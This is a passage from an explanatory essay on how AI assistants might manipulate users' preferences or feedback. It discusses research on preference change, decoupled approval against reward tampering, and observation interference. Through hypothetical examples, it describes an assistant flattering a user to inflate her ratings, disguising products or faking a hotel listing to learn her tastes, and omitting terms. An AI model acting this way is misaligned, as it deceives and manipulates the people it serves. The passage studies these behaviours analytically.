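| The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Allows quick manipulation and limits what the AI can do |
| A version of her that the designers consider right | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
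| Every version she could become, each with a veto | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Limiting an AI to planning one step ahead, a common suggestion for preventing influence, rules out influence that takes more than one step. It doesn't rule out clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and lowers the user's trust later. An AI that plans further ahead has more reason to avoid clickbait, but it can also influence the user in slower ways, so no planning horizon is safe against both.

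The veto standard is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Suppose a hotel of the wrong kind is worth −3 to Alice instead of 0, and that Rob could make her love either kind. The version of her that likes quiet would veto the lively hotel, and the version that likes company would veto the quiet one, so Rob could book neither, even if Alice had told him plainly which she wanted.

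We can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is acceptable. If the AI gave Bob running lessons that he dreaded at first and then came to love, the numbers could be the same, and many people would call the AI a good coach. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, which makes its task easier than it would be in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

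### Judging plans by the user as she is now

An approval-directed Rob wouldn't talk Alice into the hotel that is easier to book, because he judges that plan by what she would say about it now, not by her satisfaction afterwards. Similarly, an AI with an explicit utility function won't replace it with one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges that plan by its current function, which scores the plan badly.

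People sometimes judge their plans by what an imagined critic would think of them. Someone who takes pride in his honesty may long for the respect of a mentor who values honesty, and a clever lie might win it. But when he considers the lie, he imagines what the mentor would think of it and drops the idea, even if he is sure the mentor would never find out. This suggests that a generally intelligent mind can judge its plans this way. It doesn't show how to build such a mind, and some people would tell the lie.

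Building an AI this way raises two problems. A capable system may consider millions of plans, far more than Alice could inspect, so it needs a learned model of her judgment, which may be wrong in places. Her understanding also limits the AI, just as Hugh's understanding limited how well Arthur played chess. For example, a present-day engineer couldn't judge whether an AI's idea for a future technology was worth pursuing.

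Another limit is that Derek as he is now would approve of the plan that makes him miserable. Christiano's few hours of reflection might reveal the danger to him, but Derek already accepts that poetry may not make him happy, so he might still approve. If Rob updates his model of Alice every week, the standard also changes to include any shift in her tastes since the last update. Carroll and colleagues note that regular retraining may not undo a bad influence, since a person changed by that influence may ask to stay as she is.

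### Asking about one action while taking another

A model of Alice's approval has to learn from her actual ratings, which Rob's behaviour can distort. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. It may learn to turn her into someone who gives high ratings. The paper's remedy is to choose two actions independently at each step. The AI carries out one, asks the user to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

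Suppose Rob can send a neutral message, which Alice truly rates 1, or a flattering one, which she truly rates 0. The flattering message also puts her in a good mood, so she adds 3 to any rating she gives after reading it.

| Message Rob sends | Her rating of the neutral message | Her rating of the flattering message |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 |
| Flattering | 4 | 3 |

In ordinary training, Alice rates the message she has just received. She gives the neutral message 1 and the flattering one 3, so Rob learns to flatter. With *decoupled approval*, he is equally likely to ask about either message, whatever her mood. She rates the neutral message higher in both rows, so he learns to send it.

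In the version for policy-gradient training, a method that raises the probability of well-rated actions, the observed rating of an action *k* is δ(*k*) + *c*. Here δ(*k*) is the user's true approval and *c* is the distortion caused by the action the AI really took. Training changes the AI's settings by an amount proportional to

(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇ log π(*k*),

where π(*k*) is the probability of choosing *k* and the gradient ∇ log π(*k*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. Because the AI chose *k* independently of the action that caused the distortion, the average effect of *c* is its own average multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(*k*). That second average is always zero, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all rise together. On average, training therefore proceeds as though nobody had distorted the ratings, and the user doesn't have to recognise the tampering.

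Uesato and colleagues trained agents in a simulated 3D environment. Agents trained with standard methods tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed their task well. The approval signal was artificial, so the results don't show how the method would work with a person the AI could persuade.

The proof requires the distortion to add the same amount to every rating. A good mood might do that, but a change of preference wouldn't, because it raises some options relative to others. Suppose the flattering message instead gives Alice a taste for flattery, so that she then rates flattering messages 4 and still rates neutral ones 1. If Rob has so far sent each kind half the time, flattering messages now average 2 and neutral ones 1, so he learns to flatter even with decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic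 distortions don't satisfy their assumption. The proof also assumes that the user knows enough about each action's consequences to rate it accurately.

### Giving the user a way to say what she wants

Even an AI that fully shares the user's goals may have a reason to mislead her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that can change what a person sees. In one example, a user picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about its brand. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only her brand preference. The assistant will later have to choose for her, so it disguises one computer as a graphics machine to learn which type of processor she prefers.

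Rob could do the same by showing Alice a quiet hotel that was actually full. He would learn whether she preferred quiet or lively hotels and could book better ones for her in future, so the value of information gives him a reason to mislead her. He has this reason only if she picks what she likes best from the list. In principle, she could use her choice between two lively hotels as a code for whether she would have preferred a quiet one, but nobody behaves like that.

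If Rob can talk to Alice, he can ask which kind of hotel she likes instead of using a fake listing to find out. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human and the assistant can send each other unlimited messages, one of their best joint strategies is for the assistant to hide nothing and the human to take what she sees at face value. But the proof assumes that messages take no effort and that both sides understand them. If Alice finds questions tiresome, or if Rob often misreads her replies, he may again have a reason to doctor the list to learn what she likes.

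Human error can also give an assistant a reason to hide information. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual page tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. She makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With a typical formula for such mistakes, she gets about 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the full page, so the assistant shows her only the summary. Few users would object to that, but the same reasoning could lead Rob to omit the cancellation terms because they might confuse her.

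Emmons and colleagues assume that the user's preferences stay the same throughout the game. An open channel can therefore remove Rob's reason to trick Alice into revealing what she wants, but not any reason he has to change what she wants. If his score depends on how pleased she is afterwards, he could use the channel to try to change her preferences by asking about the rooftop bar.
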